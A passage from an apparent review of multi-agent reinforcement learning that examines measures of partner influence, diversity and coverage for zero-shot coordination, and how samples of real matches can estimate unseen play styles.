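Training with many partners is expensive, and McKee's experiments show that it sometimes brings no benefit. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization*, propose a way to estimate the benefit in advance. Their *Level of Influence* measures how much an agent's reward depends on which partner it gets:

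I(R; θ | φ) = average over φ and θ of D( P(R | θ, φ) ‖ P(R | φ) ).

Here φ is the agent's policy, θ is the partner's policy and R is the agent's total reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the partner makes no difference to the reward, the Level of Influence is zero. Drivers on an empty highway affect each other less than drivers at a roundabout, so training with varied partners should matter more for the roundabout.

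To estimate influence, Chen and colleagues trained six agents by self-play, took one as the agent and five as partners, and let saved copies of them play a few games together. They did this on four maps in each of four two-player games. They also measured how much better agents played with new partners after training in populations of five instead of alone. Within each game, the correlation between influence and this improvement ranged from 0.86 to 0.99.

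Each correlation is based on only four maps, so two unrelated quantities would reach a correlation of 0.86 by chance about once in 15 attempts. The results agreed across all four games, which makes chance less likely, but the games shared the same maps. The test partners were also four copies from a single training run, which is a very narrow sample of unfamiliar partners.

The researchers then used the estimates to divide a fixed training budget among the maps. They trained five agents on the map with the highest influence and one on the map with the lowest, instead of three on each. This improved average performance significantly in three of the four games. But the estimates took another 30 million training steps, a quarter of the budget, which the researchers did not count in the comparison. A rougher estimate took 10 million steps and worked about as well.

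A high Level of Influence doesn't guarantee that the agent has anything to learn. Suppose the robot always waits on the left and has three equally common teammates, one who passes left, one who passes to the middle and one who passes right. The Level of Influence is 0.92 bits. It is also 0.92 bits if one teammate passes left and the other two never pass, even though the robot then has nothing to gain by waiting elsewhere.

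### Do the measures predict performance with strangers?

Recent evidence is limited. *PopGen* measures diversity by comparing the written descriptions from which it generates partners. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers e(i) of length 1, and diversity is the average distance between them:

diversity = average over pairs of √( 2 (1 − e(i) · e(j)) ).

In Overcooked, the measure rose from 0 with one distinct partner to 0.51 with four, then leveled off. Performance with new partners followed a similar pattern. Agents trained with one or two distinct partners scored about zero with at least one test partner, while the worst score was clearly higher for agents trained with three or more. However, the experiment varied diversity only by changing the number of distinct partners. A plain count would have predicted the improvement too, so the experiment doesn't show that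 the descriptions add any information.

In the same study, the number of partners in a population could be a misleading measure of its coverage. The populations from self-play and Fictitious Co-Play consisted mostly of partners who fetched onions. Agents trained with these partners had rarely needed to fetch onions themselves, and during the tests they never put one in a pot.

One can also compare training partners directly with test partners, which is closer to what coverage means. *CooT* (2025) did this for one Overcooked kitchen, using 10,000 random states. The average divergence between the actions of training and test partners was 0.33, compared with 0.30 between a random policy and the test partners. By this measure, a partner who acts at random would cover the test partners better than the actual training partners do. A random policy has no strategy for the agent to learn, but it gives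 every action some probability, so it is never as far from another policy as one that always chooses different actions.

The number of best responses covered has the strongest support of these measures, but it is among the hardest to calculate. In a large game, researchers cannot list every possible partner or be sure that training has found the best response to each.

### What a sample from real use can add

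Even a perfect count of best responses describes only the training population and the game. Suppose the robot's training covers three kinds of pass. The tables above would look the same if 95% of its future teammates played in a fourth way that nobody thought of. They would also look the same if all its future teammates passed left, which would make the additional variety unnecessary.

Developers can learn about deployment by recording a random sample of real matches. If they check 300 and find no situations that were missing from training, they can be 95% confident that such situations occur in less than 1% of matches like these. They can also use the sample to estimate the ratios in the coverage bound. If teammates who pass right appear in 20% of real matches but only 10% of training matches, their ratio is 2, and developers can include them in training more often.

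Developers can also use a sample to estimate how much it has missed. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, the chance that the next match shows a new style of play is about equal to the share of sampled matches whose style appeared only once. If 40 of 1,000 recorded matches each showed a style that appeared in no other, about 4% of future matches should show a style that isn't in the sample. The developers still have to decide what counts as one style, which is difficult, as the attacks on KataGo showed.

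Developers can use recordings of what people do to choose better events for a method like ZSC-Eval. They can also test the policy on real cases, as OpenAI did in some of its tests, without having to define diversity. But recordings show how people behave around the current system. Teammates may adapt to the robot's habits, and people who find it frustrating may stop playing, so the recordings can overstate how compatible the system is with the public. Teammates may also play differently with a new version of the robot.

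Random samples of ordinary matches are least useful for rare disasters and deliberate attacks, because they usually miss both. Developers learn more about attacks by measuring how much computation it takes to train an opponent that beats the finished agent.
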